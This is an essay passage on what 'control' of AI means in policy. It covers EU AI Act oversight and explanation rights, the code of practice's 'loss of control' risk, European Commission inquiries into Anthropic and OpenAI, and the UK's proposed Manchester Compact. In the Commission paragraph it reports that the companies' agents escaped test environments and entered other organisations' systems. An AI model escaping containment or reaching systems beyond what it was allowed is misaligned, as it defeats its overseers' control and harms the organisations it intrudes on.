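Governments use the word "control" in both senses, often in the same document. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This is control over AI, and its purpose, according to the same article, is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

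The stop button belongs to someone who works for the employer, not to the applicant. If the employer is happy with a system that wrongly rejects her, the oversight may work as intended and still not help her. Article 86 of the act does more for her control of her own affairs, because it entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. With an explanation, she can find out what went wrong and challenge the decision.

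The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also mixes the two ideas. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models are to assess the risk of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk, though manipulation could also be a loss of control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

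The European Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI concern the narrower sense of control. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission was asking how the two companies contain and test their models. In December, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies, whose agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission's questions are sensible after what happened that summer, but repairing every test environment would not make businesses that rely on the companies' models any better able to manage without those models.

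The UK government's plan is broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
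3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is control over AI, and the next two would give governments the information they need to exercise it. Only the last is about what people want AI for, and it is the vaguest of the four. None of them covers whether people keep the skills to work without AI, or how much a country may depend on a few suppliers. Burnham also emphasizes control over AI, writing in summary that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His statement that elected governments should shape AI's future comes closer to the idea of people keeping control of their own affairs.

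The compact faces the couriers' problem on a larger scale, since each country gains from the others' restraint but may lose by its own. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed a light-touch framework for AI proposed by the United States in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that every company has to take it upon itself to develop the technology safely. That is good advice for a company that would be badly hurt by its own mistakes, but it doesn't help much where caution means losing business to a less careful competitor. The governments could still change their minds, particularly on incident reporting, which costs a company relatively little.

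Some of what Burnham announced doesn't need anybody else's agreement. The Prime Minister's Office said attackers probably used AI tools in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. In response, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. A planned law would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has also set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of these measures would make it more likely that people still get their benefits on time, even though they wouldn't make the attackers' AI any less capable.
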